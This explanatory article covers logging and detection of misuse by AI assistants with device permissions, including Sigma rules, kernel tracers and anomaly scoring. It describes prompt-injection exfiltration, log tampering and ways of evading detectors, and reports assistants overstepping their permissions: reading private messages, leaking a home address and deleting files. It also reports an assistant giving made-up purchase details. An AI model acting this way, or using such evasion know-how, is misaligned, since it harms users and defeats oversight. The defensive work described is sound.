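# Detecting misuse of AI assistants with device permissions from their logs

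## What can an assistant with device permissions do, and what counts as misuse?

An AI assistant with device permissions carries out a person's requests by acting on a phone or computer, or in the accounts connected to it. It can read files, send messages, run programs and buy things, within the rights the person has granted. Misuse is any use of those rights that the user or the device's owner did not authorise, whoever or whatever caused it. Most of these actions leave entries in a log, which is usually where people have to look for misuse.

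A chatbot can help to word an email, while an assistant can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it without step-by-step instructions (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri, on the iPhone since 2011, could also act, but only in fixed ways. *Personal LLM Agents* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes how most commercial products worked. Developers wrote a template for each task, and the software matched the user's command to the nearest template and followed its steps. This was reliable but narrow. It also meant that somebody could, in principle, list every sequence of actions the assistant would ever perform, which is impossible when a language model chooses the steps.

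### From a request to an action

When someone says "tell Ana I will be late" to an assistant on an Android phone, the assistant's software passes the sentence to a language model, along with a list of tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching the calendar, looking up a contact or sending a text. The model only produces text, some of which takes the form of a tool call, which gives the name of a function and its arguments. The assistant's software runs the function and returns the result to the model, which either issues another call or stops.

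The request leaves out nearly everything that the task needs (which Ana, late for what, which number), so the model has to plan a way of finding out. A plausible run looks like this:

| Tool call | Permission that the operating system checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search today's calendar for "Ana" | Read the calendar | Lunch at 13:00 with Ana Ruiz |
| Search contacts for "Ana Ruiz" | Read contacts | One mobile number |
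| Send a text to that number | Send text messages | Ana learns that lunch will start late |

At each call, the operating system checks whether the user has granted the app the permission it needs. The user made that decision once, perhaps months earlier, when the app first requested the permission. The call goes through if the permission was granted. Otherwise it fails, and the model may well try another route, such as searching old messages for Ana's number.

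The check covers little beyond the app and the kind of resource. The operating system does not compare the call with the sentence about Ana. Permission to read the calendar covers every appointment in it, and permission to send texts covers every phone number. Desktop computers often restrict programs even less, because a program that a user starts can generally open any file that user can open.

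### The assistants now in use

Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can read and edit source files and run commands on a developer's computer. They commonly work under the developer's own account, so unless someone restricts their access, they can reach most of what the developer can.

OpenClaw is a self-hosted assistant, which users install and run on their own machines. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) treats it as one example of a large family and lists 31 such projects, including an Android variant and one built for older phones. The paper calls the whole class "insecure by default" because it combines four properties: the assistants read material from untrusted sources, continue tasks without waiting for a person, accept extensions, and often run with access to files, passwords and the operating system. The paper offers a design framework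 and no experiments, so it is better evidence of how these systems are built than of how often they fail.

The consumer products are newer. OpenAI launched Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working between chats, in September 2026, and on 2 December it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. A dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that subscribers in the United States approve a dot's purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet, and that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an everyday use in which a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper,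 checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

Muse, which Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, does similar work. Meta's *Introducing Muse* states that users decide which apps Muse connects to and whether it may only read email or also send it. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, and shows the user an audit trail of what it has done and plans to do. A separate program called the Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends to the internet.

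Both products do most of their work on computers other than the user's phone. Each dot has its own computer, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), and Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, describes a dedicated Linux machine in Meta's cloud with a browser and a command line. The steps from request to action are the same there, but permissions are checked in different places. When Muse sends an email, it relies on the permission the user gave when connecting the mailbox, and the phone's operating system may not be involved. Tasks such as the message to Ana could move back to the phone. Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026), in *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini’s job on Android*, found unreleased code that would let ChatGPT place calls, send texts and view the screen on Android, with the user's permission.

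### Four causes of misuse

The simplest cause of misuse is a person with access to the device or the account. A thief holding an unlocked phone, or a relative who knows the passcode, can ask the assistant to act in the owner's name without knowing where the owner keeps anything. The person may also be the regular user. An employee who tells a coding assistant on a company laptop to copy the customer list to a private account is authorising something the company has not. Self-hosted assistants can also be misused remotely. Li and colleagues describe installations with weak authentication, where a stranger's request runs with the same permissions as a legitimate one.

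Prompt injection requires no access. An attacker plants text in a web page, message or file, and the assistant reads it during ordinary work and follows it as an instruction. This works because the model receives the user's request and the material it looks up as the same kind of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts carry the user's authority. In the example above, the assistant might come across a stranger's calendar invitation while looking for Ana, and the invitation might contain an instruction to send the contact list to an outside address. An assistant with permissions can fetch the list and send it, whereas a chatbot could only give a bad answer.

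The companies do not claim to have solved this problem. Sheasha, a vice-president at Meta, writes that Muse's designers assumed it might be under attack and tried to limit the damage. Meta also offers up to $130,000 to researchers who demonstrate an injection that affects one user. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that a web page with hidden instructions could still mislead a dot, although its safeguards make this less likely.

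A malicious extension reaches the assistant when the user installs it. Extensions (also called skills or plugins) give an assistant new abilities and run with whatever rights it already has. The harmful part may be code that copies local files to an outside server, or a few lines of instructions in an otherwise useful workflow. It may also arrive later, in an update to an extension that was harmless when installed. A malicious extension is present in every session until someone removes it, whereas an injected web page affects only the sessions in which the assistant reads it, unless the assistant stores the text in its memory.

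The remaining cause is the assistant exceeding its request, with no attacker involved. It guesses wrongly at what an unclear instruction means, or widens the task, and does something the user never wanted. Li and colleagues call this "harmful misoperation", and their examples include overwriting the wrong set of files and sending information to unintended recipients. A small case would be texting the wrong person when the contact list holds two people called Ana. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a much larger case in which, if the account is accurate, a developer lost 48,000 files to Claude Code in 103 seconds.

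A detector has reason to cover malfunctions, where nobody meant any harm, as well as deliberate misuse, because a log entry need not show why the assistant acted. For example, an entry might show that the assistant emailed a tax return to an address outside the user's contacts. A thief, a hidden line in a web page or an extension may have asked for that, or the assistant may have picked the wrong "Sam" from an address book. The function, file and recipient can be identical in all four cases. Telling them apart requires context, such as the user's request and the text the assistant had just read, which the log may not include. A detector that left out malfunctions would therefore have to know the cause before it raised an alert. Many people would still reserve the word "misuse" for cases where someone meant harm, and the distinction matters for blame and for the remedy. A developer fixes a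 faulty assistant, whereas a stolen account calls for new passwords and perhaps the police.

Within weeks of Muse's launch, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Reuters, November 2026) described internal company posts that Reuters had reviewed. According to the posts, Muse had accessed encrypted personal messages, given users made-up information about purchases, and sent them chats that seemed to be meant for other people. Internal posts are better evidence than one customer's complaint, but they do not show how often such problems occur.

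Of the three problems, going into private messages is the clearest candidate for misuse of a permission. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it protects messages as they travel between devices, and a program with access to the messaging app on either device can read them as the user does. Sending chats to the wrong people may have been a fault in Meta's service rather than an action the assistant took. Inventing purchase details is a factual error and need not involve any permission.

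*Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* (Haslam, 2026) reported an earlier complaint that Muse had startled a journalist by referring to confidential messages the journalist had not given it access to. Meta says that Muse will not access data a user tells it to ignore, but Haslam concluded that this did not appear to be true. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* focuses instead on what assistants may do after people have granted them access to a considerable amount of personal data. The two readings are compatible. A user who tells an assistant to leave something alone can easily believe they have withheld a permission, which the operating system would enforce, when they have only made a request to the model.

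### Why permission checks do not settle the matter

A permission check determines only whether a program may use a resource. An assistant can pass every check and still do something its user would have forbidden.

Permitted actions can amount to misuse when combined. The request about Ana requires the assistant to read the calendar and send a text, and the same two rights are enough to send a stranger the user's movements for the coming month. The permission check can't detect purpose, since a search of the contacts looks much the same whether the assistant is looking up one number or gathering a list for someone else. A right to send messages also covers any message, whatever its content or recipient. According to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, a YouTuber said that Muse, while handling a sale for him, gave out his home address without permission and that a stranger then turned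 up. A seller presumably wants such an assistant to write to buyers, so if his account is right, the fault lay in what the message contained and who received it.

Finer permissions would help a little. For example, an operating system could let an assistant text only people in the contact list. That would stop some transfers to strangers, but it would also stop the assistant from texting a plumber the user hasn't contacted before. Narrower rules block more legitimate requests, and people install these products largely because they can ask for things that no developer listed in advance.

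Dots and Muse partly fill the gap by asking the user to confirm sensitive steps. This is better than a permission granted once and forgotten, particularly for purchases, where the user can see the price and the shop. But Meta's examples of actions that need confirmation are sending an email and making a purchase. An assistant that asked before every read would be close to useless, yet reading was the complaint in the case of the private messages. A single approval can also cover a lot of later activity. Xcelcor notes that after a user approves one login with a saved password, the dot stays signed in to that website until the session expires. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two commercial products in 2025 and concludes that user approval "is not a reliable security boundary", because an attacker can hide instructions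 from the user while leaving them readable to the model.

Automatic gates such as Muse's Sentinel can check more than a permission setting does, and they do so before the action happens. But a gate on outgoing traffic works mainly when data leaves, and it has to decide quickly, often before later steps show what the action was for. Some misuse will get past the permissions, confirmations and gate, and somebody then has to find it in the logs.

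Security engineers call that work intrusion detection. It means examining records of activity on a computer or network, as it happens or afterwards, for signs of use that the owner did not authorise. A detection system raises an alert when activity matches a known harmful pattern (a signature) or differs too much from a learned description of normal activity (a profile). A person or another program then decides how to respond.

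## What do the logs record about an assistant's actions?

An assistant's actions can appear in the transcript it keeps of its session, traces of its tool calls, the operating system's events, and a phone's history of permission use. The transcript and tool-call traces show what the user asked and which function the model called, but they may not show what a program did after the assistant started it. The system events and permission history show the program's activity but usually contain nothing about the user's request.

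The message to Ana required a search of the contacts. Suppose the assistant does this on a laptop with a small script that opens an address-book file, or on a phone with the contacts permission. The search would leave entries roughly like these:

| Record | Entry for the search | What the entry omits |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | The user's message, a call to search contacts for "Ana Ruiz", and the number it returned | Anything else the script did |
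| Tool-call trace | The contact search ran at 12:41:07, took 80 milliseconds and succeeded | Often the request, and whether the user had allowed the search |
| Operating-system events | The assistant started a script, which opened the address-book file | The name the script searched for, and why |
| Phone permission record | The assistant's app used Contacts | Which contact, and for which request |

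### The assistant's own transcript

The transcript usually holds the most information about an assistant's actions. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) worked out what data the self-hosted assistant OpenClaw leaves on a disk in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*. They installed it on a virtual Linux machine, carried out a series of actions, copied the disk after each one, and compared successive copies to find which files had changed. They also read the source code to learn what the files meant.

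Nearly everything the assistant records is in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. Each session has its own file, with one line per event. The line for a tool call gives the function, its arguments and an identifier, and a later line with the same identifier gives the result, the time and whether the call failed. Messages that arrive through Telegram include the sender's name and account number, which helps show whether the owner or somebody else made a request. When the assistant edits a file with its own tools, the session file also includes the text the assistant wrote, so an investigator can often rebuild earlier versions of the edited file.

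When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw leaves the session's file on the disk, where anyone who lists the folder will find it. OpenClaw removes the session from its index and adds "deleted" and a time to the file's name.

An altered transcript is harder to spot, but an investigator can check it against OpenClaw's runtime log, which is stored in a different folder and records when each tool call starts and ends. Both records use the same identifiers, so the investigator can match them call by call. If the runtime log lists seven calls and the transcript only five, somebody may have removed two from the transcript. Gruber and Hilgert treat such a gap as a sign of tampering rather than proof. The investigator has to act quickly, because OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours. A person who can edit one of the files can probably edit the other, so finding no gap is less informative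 than finding one.

Even an unaltered transcript is incomplete. OpenClaw assembles the model's input from the conversation, memory files and settings, but it doesn't keep the exact text, and those sources may have changed since. The transcript includes only the reasoning that the model's provider returns, which for current Claude and Gemini models is a summary. An investigator can't rely on repeating the request to find out what happened, because the assistant may act differently. In the study, the assistant sometimes handled the same reminder request by creating a scheduled job and sometimes by editing a file of recurring tasks.

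The study covered one version of OpenClaw on one operating system and did not examine main memory or network traffic. The developers change the software quickly, so the file locations may become outdated before the method does.

### Traces of tool calls

Developers can record tool calls inside the assistant's software by adding code that writes an entry whenever a function runs. They can also record them at a gateway, a separate program that passes the calls to outside services. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and compares 16 logging systems by where, what and how they record.

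The survey distinguishes between recording whole runs, individual calls to models or tools, and communication between assistants or components. Most systems record individual calls well but communication less consistently, because recording what happened at both ends of an exchange does not by itself preserve the link between them.

Most of the systems log from inside the assistant's software, where they can easily read the session and the model's messages, but they can miss actions in components that nobody has modified to log them. A gateway records every call that passes through it, whichever program made the call, but has to work out which session each call belongs to. Only a few systems combine both methods.

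The systems commonly record inputs, results and timings, but less often record reasoning or permissions. Wang and colleagues describe only three of the 16 systems as recording permission information, which includes granted rights, limits on access and the privileges under which an action ran. Without this information, an investigator cannot tell from the log whether an action went beyond what the user had allowed. One of the three systems links each action to its authorisation at a shared gateway. Another stores access-related details with the identities of the assistants involved, and the third records the path of execution to check it against a policy. These are research systems, so the count does not show how many commercial products record permissions.

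*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) states this problem formally. For example, a rule might require an assistant to get the user's approval before it sends an email. A program that checks the log against the rule can return "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". The result is undecidable if any field the rule needs is absent from every entry that could be relevant to the rule. So if a log has no field for approvals, the program can't determine whether any email complied, however many entries the log has.

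Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a security tool, uses "hooks", which are points where some assistants let an outside program inspect what they are doing. According to Microsoft, Defender inspects the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and the response that comes back. It makes a quick check at each point and does not monitor the assistant's process continuously. If the assistant runs a script, the hook exposes the command that starts it, but another record is needed to show what the script does next. When Defender detects a prompt injection, it records the detection on the device and sends the security team an alert that includes the tree of programs involved. It can block the action or, in audit mode, let it continue.

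Microsoft Defender's monitoring of AI agents was still in preview in November 2026. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) lists support for Claude Code, Codex, GitHub's Copilot command-line tool and the Copilot app. For assistants without hooks, Defender can inspect network requests instead. Administrators who want excerpts of the prompts as evidence must turn on a separate setting, which reduces privacy.

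Defender also keeps an inventory of the assistants on company computers. The fields Microsoft lists include the assistant's name and version, its process, the device and user, when Defender first saw it, the outside tool servers connected to it, and whether it approves its own actions automatically. Investigators can use this last field to judge whether a person was likely to have confirmed a step. The inventory covers more than 20 types of local assistant and related software, but an entry shows only that an assistant was present on a device and does not record its individual actions.

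### Operating-system events

An operating system can record each time a program starts, opens a file or makes a connection, even when the program is a script that an assistant has just written. These records cover a broad range of actions but do not identify the program behind them as an assistant.

Canale and Soulis (2026) studied this on Windows in *Detecting Shadow AI*. They aimed to find assistants that employees run without their company's approval, which is a narrower task than finding misuse. Much ordinary software holds an internet connection and runs commands, as a coding assistant does, so a rule that looks for this behavior would also flag that software.

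Two programs are "behavioural twins" if they behave identically but differ in identity, for example in the service they contact. One script might send requests to a language model and pass commands to the computer, and its twin would be the same script connected to a catalogue of software packages. If *b* stands for everything a detector can observe about behaviour, then *b*(assistant) = *b*(twin). Any detector *f* that uses only *b* must therefore classify both the same way, so it either misses the assistant or raises a false alarm on the twin.

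The test used 12 synthetic assistants and nine harmless workloads, three of them twins, on one workstation. These are the majority results of five runs with a standard user's rights:

| Detection method | Assistants flagged, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | Twins flagged, of 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Script interpreter with a web connection and a command shell | 9 | 4 | 3 |
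| Any program with a web connection and a command shell | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Canale and Soulis's Agent Detector also identifies the remote service. It looks for the service's name in Windows' cache of recent internet lookups, or matches the service's address to a range the provider has published. It checks other traces too, such as configuration settings and the ports that locally run models use.

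The perfect score overstates how well Agent Detector works. Canale and Soulis corrected the program after earlier runs exposed errors, and they ran the scans within seconds of each assistant starting, while the lookup was still in the store. Even so, the program caught two of the 12 assistants in only three of the five runs. When they scanned at random moments for an assistant that connected intermittently, Agent Detector reported it in 15 of 40 scans. It missed an assistant that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux virtual machine, and one that reached its model through an unfamiliar relay.

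The twins are strong evidence against the two simple rules but weaker evidence against behavioural detection in general, because Canale and Soulis did not test a detector that could use the rhythm of a model's responses or the delay between a response and the next command. Still, where the service's identity is available, reading it takes less effort.

### Recorders in the kernel

Another approach is to start with a known assistant and record everything that follows from its requests. Several research systems do this from the kernel, the core of the operating system, using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs there.

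Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, record at two points. One is the function that encrypts traffic to the language model, where the text is still readable. The other is the kernel itself, where programs start, files open and connections begin. AgentSight then links the model's text to the events with three clues:

- The program descends from the assistant's own process.
- The event follows a model response within a short window, set at 100 to 500 milliseconds.
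- A file name, address or command in the response also appears in the event.

In one test, a coding assistant that had been asked to build a program followed a link to a page whose hidden instructions led it to send the computer's account file to an outside server. AgentSight captured everything from opening the page to sending the file, and merged 521 events into 37. It slowed three ordinary coding tasks by 2.9% on average. The clues still only support inferences, and I expect the time window to be least reliable when an assistant is doing several things at once.

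*AgentLoupe* (2026) describes a system in which the kernel numbers each new prompt as it leaves the assistant and attaches the same number to every program, file and connection that follows. An investigator can then use the number to group a prompt with its consequences, instead of having to infer the link later. The system recognises prompts and responses by keywords in the traffic, so a change in message format could presumably break it.

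The chain can also be lost when an assistant writes a file that an unrelated program later opens, because the two programs have no common ancestor. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by marking the assistant's process. The mark passes to any program the process starts, any file it writes, and any program that later reads the file. When a marked program ends, its parent receives the mark too.

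In a test of Agent-Warden, an assistant's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an independent script on the same machine then caused another program to read it. Langfuse, which records events inside an assistant's software, recorded none of the later steps. Agent-Warden linked them in all 30 runs of each of its two versions, on two types of processor, and slowed the computers by 0.2% to 3.5%. Its marks on programs and files show only possible influence, because a parent program receives one even if it never used its child's output. Agent-Warden also records no prompts, does not yet follow data over the network, and loses the marks on files when the computer restarts.

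These recorders have to run on the computer where the assistant works. Dots and Muse do most of their work in the cloud, so a recorder on the user's laptop would miss nearly all of it.

### Permission records on phones

Phones give their owners a simpler record, organised by app and permission. Apple's *About App Privacy Report* explains that an iPhone can show how often and when each app used data such as contacts, photos or location over the past seven days, and which internet domains the app contacted. The owner has to turn the report on first, and turning it off erases the data. The phone encrypts the report and keeps it on the device, which protects privacy but prevents a company's security team from collecting it centrally.

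Android's privacy dashboard covers the last 24 hours on Android 12 and the last seven days on Android 13, according to Google. Google's *Explain access to more sensitive information* describes the dashboard's timelines for location, camera and microphone. For contacts, calendar and phone, the dashboard shows only that an app used the permission recently, according to BGR's *These Built-In Android Features Show Every Privacy Permission You've Ever Granted*.

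Neither record connects a use of a permission to a request. An assistant can also operate another app's screen. If it orders a taxi that way, the taxi app reads the location, and the entry would presumably name the taxi app rather than the assistant.

Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* promises to close part of this gap with a history of which assistants were active and which apps they used in the previous 24 hours. Android Authority found an "Agents" page in a test version of Android 17, but the page was still empty and the fuller history had not arrived. Even the promised history would name the assistants and apps without listing individual actions.

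### Whose action was it?

If a coding assistant sends an email from a developer's account, the mail server records the developer as the sender. The account is correct, but the entry is misleading about who acted. To show who did, the log has to link the user, the assistant, the session and the action. The assistant's identity shows that the developer may not have written the email. An investigator can use the session to find the request, and the action's identifier to find the exact call and whatever the assistant had read just before it.

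Real chains of actions can be longer. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one assistant hands a task to a second assistant, which uses an extension to call an outside service. A log may record only the second assistant's call, not who began the task or how the extension became involved.

Companies can give some assistants their own identity. According to Scalzi, Microsoft's directory gives each managed assistant an entry with named owners and its own sign-in log. Other systems may still attribute an assistant's actions on a laptop to the user.

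Labels inside a transcript can also mislead. OpenClaw can start a helper to do part of a task, and the helper's transcript lists the main assistant's instructions as messages from the "user". Gruber and Hilgert show how to follow the session identifiers back to the main assistant. They also suggest sorting actions into those the user directly requested, those the assistant inferred from an unclear request, those it began itself, and those whose origin nobody can determine. Without the last group, an investigator would have to guess where some actions came from.

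Canale and Soulis came across the problem by accident while using an AI coding assistant to run their experiment. Agent Detector correctly attributed a tool server from the test to that assistant, which had indirectly started it. To keep the test separate, they launched each program through another one that exited immediately, which broke its link to the assistant. An attacker could do the same, which is one reason Agent-Warden keeps its marks after a parent program has exited.

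Even a complete chain identifies an account, not the person using it. If a thief uses the owner's unlocked phone, the record will look as if the owner made every request.

### When a log can serve as evidence

A log is useful as evidence only if its users can tell whether someone has changed it. Nian and colleagues grade this protection in four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can alter an entry undetected. An append-only log prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a short code computed from the previous entry, so a change to entry 40 breaks the link to entry 41. Signed entries also let an outsider check the log without trusting the system that produced it.

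None of these methods protects a log completely. Someone who controls an entire hash-chained log can change an entry and recompute every code after it, and the change can go undetected unless a recent code is also stored elsewhere. An intruder who obtains the signing key can sign false entries. A valid signature shows only that an entry has not changed since the system signed it, not that the entry was accurate.

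OpenClaw's transcripts are ordinary files in the user's home directory, which an assistant with broad file access could rewrite. Copying each entry to another computer as it appears would make this much harder. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds for a stronger system, which checked actions before they ran and wrote tamper-evident records. Yet only two of the existing approaches they reviewed offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

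A log's reliability also depends on which programs can write to it. Agent Detector shows employees a notice about unapproved assistants and records when they accept it. Canale and Soulis point out that any program running under the employee's account, presumably including the assistant, could write the same entry. They advise companies to accept the detector's scan results only if the entries carry the identity of the Windows system account.

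Missing entries are harder to judge than altered ones. If a log shows no approval step, the assistant may have skipped the step or the software may have failed to record it. Logging the start and end of each stage would help distinguish these cases. Agent Detector applies a similar idea to whole computers. It writes a summary after every scan, even when it finds nothing, so that people can notice when a computer stops reporting.

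## How do signature-based and anomaly-based detection work on a log?

Signature-based detection looks for known harmful patterns, and anomaly-based detection looks for departures from a profile of normal activity. When a signature triggers an alert, the matched pattern explains why, but someone must have written the signature beforehand. A profile can flag activity that nobody has described, but it can't show whether that activity is harmful.

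Older texts often call signature matching "misuse detection". For example, *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) contrasts "misuse intrusion detection" with "anomaly intrusion detection". The older name is confusing because people use both methods to look for misuse.

### How a Sigma rule works

Most security products have their own query language, so a search written for one won't run in another. Sigma is a common format for signatures that solves this problem. An analyst writes the signature once, as a short text file, and a converter translates it for each product. According to Panther's *Sigma Rules*, Florian Roth and Thomas Patzke released the format in 2017. SigmaHQ maintains the public collection of more than 3,000 rules.

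The simple rule below is for an assistant's tool-call log. It raises an alert when the assistant reads a private SSH key, a file that lets whoever holds it log in to other computers. Real logs will have other field names.

```yaml
title: Assistant reads a private SSH key
status: experimental
logsource:
  product: assistant
  category: tool_call
detection:
  selection:
    tool.name: read_files
    tool.path|contains: '/.ssh/id_'
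  public_key:
    tool.path|endswith: '.pub'
  condition: selection and not public_key
falsepositives:
  - The user asked the assistant to check or move a key
level: high
```

The `logsource` part identifies the kind of log, which the converter uses to set where to search. The tests are under `detection`. The `selection` group matches only if both of its lines are true: the function is `read_files`, and the path contains `/.ssh/id_`, which normally begins the names of SSH keys. The `public_key` group describes an exception for the public half of a key, which people share freely and whose name ends in `.pub`. The `condition` line combines the two groups. The remaining lines help the analyst who receives the alert and don't affect what matches.

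A published Linux rule, which SANS Internet Storm Center reproduces, has the same layout. It matches any logged command that contains both `chattr` and `-i`, which together remove a file's protection against changes.

Applied to four entries in an assistant's log, the SSH rule gives these results:

| Entry | Tool call | Result |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | `read_files`, `~/notes.txt` | No alert, because the path doesn't match |
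| 2 | `read_files`, `~/.ssh/id_ed25519.pub` | No alert, because of the exception |
| 3 | `read_files`, `~/.ssh/id_ed25519` | Alert |
| 4 | `run_command`, `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519` | No alert, because the function is different |

Entries 3 and 4 both give the assistant the private key, but only entry 3 causes an alert, because the rule covers the file-reading function and not the command line. The rule's author could add another group for commands that mention the key. An assistant could still run a script that builds the path from pieces, so the full name would never appear in the log.

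Some parts of the Sigma language exist because attackers disguise what they do. *Rules*, from the manual for Wazuh, a security platform that uses Sigma, describes a modifier that finds Base64-encoded text and another that recognises a command's options whichever dash or slash introduces them. Wazuh departs from the Sigma standard by putting the title under a `metadata` heading and treating `logsource` as a label that doesn't affect matching. It also rejects any rule that refers to a field not on its own list, because such a rule would look active but never match. That check would be useful for assistants' logs, where many fields may be missing.

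A single log entry often isn't enough to identify misuse. *Sigma Rules*, a guide from the security company Sekoia, describes correlation rules, which match only when several events occur within a time limit. An analyst could use one to raise an alert when an assistant reads a private key and then contacts an unfamiliar address within five minutes.

### Why signatures are precise, and what they miss

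An alert from the SSH rule shows the analyst the rule's title, the path that matched, and a note on possible causes of a false alarm. The analyst can check these quickly and can predict whether the rule will flag a future entry. Few legitimate actions match a narrow rule, so it tends to have high precision, meaning that a large share of its alerts are real misuse.

The security company Elastic publishes a working signature of this kind, called *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files*. It matches when a listed program opens, creates or changes a file that usually holds passwords, login cookies or command-line settings. The list covers about 20 assistants and similar tools, including Claude, Codex and Cursor. The rule ignores certain Windows files called "Local State", presumably because harmless desktop programs keep files with that name. Elastic created the rule in December 2025 and updated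 it in September 2026.

The rule is public, so anyone can see what it leaves out. Its description mentions SSH keys, but the list of file names in version 8 includes no private key files, only `known_hosts`, which records the computers a user has connected to. On Linux, the rule covers files that an assistant creates but not files it reads, because Elastic has not yet implemented file-read events there. An assistant on a Linux laptop could therefore read a stored password without triggering the rule.

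The rule also depends on the program's name. OpenClaw runs inside Node, a common program for running JavaScript, so its actions appear under the name "node", which is not on the list. A separate Elastic rule, *Execution via OpenClaw Agent*, covers this case. It matches when a Node program whose command line contains OpenClaw or one of its earlier names starts a command shell, Python or one of several other tools. It exempts two commands that list devices on the local network, which suggests that OpenClaw runs them in normal use.

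This second rule is probably much less precise than the first. An assistant that works through the command line starts a shell for almost everything it does, so most matches are likely to come from ordinary requests. A signature that describes activity this broadly will match a lot of harmless activity.

The main weakness of signature-based detection is that it misses harmful activity that nobody has described. In May 2026, *Suspicious Creation of Agentic Coding Skill Files in Sensitive Locations* (Poudel, 2026) added a Sigma rule for cases where someone puts an assistant's skill file in a folder that any program can write to. If an attacker had used this trick in April, the rule could not have raised an alert at the time. People can write a rule before an attack occurs, but only if they imagine the attack first.

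Prompt injection is especially hard to describe with a signature. A rule can search for the words "ignore your previous instructions", but an attacker can give the same order in other words or another language. SigmaHQ lists a project called Agent Threat Rules, whose format covers signatures of prompt injection and tampered tools and can be converted to Sigma. A shared format helps people share signatures sooner, so known attacks go unnoticed for less time, but it doesn't help with an attack that is new to everyone.

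### Counting actions and measuring deviations

In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Denning proposed a general way to look for intrusions without describing them. She assumed that security violations show up as abnormal patterns in a system's records. The model keeps profiles of how each subject, such as a user or a program, normally behaves toward each object, such as a file. Each profile combines a measurable quantity with a statistical model of its usual values. A set of rules updates the profiles and flags abnormal behaviour.

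Denning designed the model to be independent of any particular system or type of intrusion, so it carries over easily to an assistant. The subject could be the assistant, the object the contact list, and the measure the number of lookups per day. A simple statistical model then gives each new day a deviation score:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the new count, *μ* is the mean of the past counts, and *σ* is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they usually vary. Suppose the assistant looked up 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 contacts on five ordinary days. The mean is 6. The differences from the mean are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, their squares average 4, and the square root of 4 gives a standard deviation of 2. On the sixth day the assistant looks up 13 contacts:

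*z* = (13 − 6) / 2 = 3.5

A detector that alerts on any score above 3 would flag this day, but not a day with 11 lookups, which would score 2.5. A reliable profile needs more than five days of data, but the calculation is the same.

This score can exaggerate how suspicious rare actions are. If an assistant made one purchase in the past 50 days, the mean is 0.02 purchases per day and the standard deviation is 0.14. The next purchase scores (1 − 0.02) / 0.14 = 7, twice the score of the day with 13 lookups, although buying something twice in two months is hardly suspicious. Detectors can handle such cases with a longer history or a different statistical model, but only if someone notices the problem.

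A threshold on a single count can also miss typical attacks. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 harmless and staged malicious sessions from real assistants, averaging about 3,500 system events each. They turned each session's system log into 57 numbers, such as how often programs opened files and how many different addresses they contacted. Even on the numbers that best separated the two groups, the median harmless session matched the median malicious one, and the groups differed only in roughly the top tenth of values. A threshold on one of these counts could therefore catch only the extreme sessions. Some of the overlap is by design, because King and colleagues chose harmless tasks that used the same kinds of system events as the attacks.

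### Checking the order of actions

Counts of actions don't capture their order. An assistant that opens a file after reading a message may be following an instruction in the message, but it can't be if it opened the file first. Forrest and colleagues developed a simple way to include order, by recording which actions normally follow one another.

They studied system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open or read a file. They chose programs that ran with full rights over the computer, partly because such programs do a limited range of things and change less over time than users do. The whole list of calls from one run of a program may never occur again, but short stretches of the list were very repetitive.

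The method moves a small window along the record of normal activity. For each call, it notes which calls came one place later, two places later, and so on up to *k* places later. It then moves the same window along a new record and counts the combinations that are not in the database. For a record of *L* calls, the largest possible number of mismatches is *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2). The paper works through this normal sequence with *k* = 3:

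open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

A new record is identical except that its fourth call is "open" instead of "mmap". This change produces four mismatches out of a maximum of 3 × (8 − 2) = 18, so the score is 4/18, or 22%.

In the main experiment, Forrest and colleagues sent 112 artificial messages through sendmail, a program that delivers email. The messages covered as many normal situations as the researchers could think of and produced more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, this activity produced a database of about 1,500 entries, with hardly any new entries after the first 3,000 calls. Other ordinary programs, such as a web server and a file-transfer program, differed clearly from sendmail's database. Attacks on sendmail and on a printing program also produced mismatches, with scores from 0.3% to 5.3% for a window of 11.

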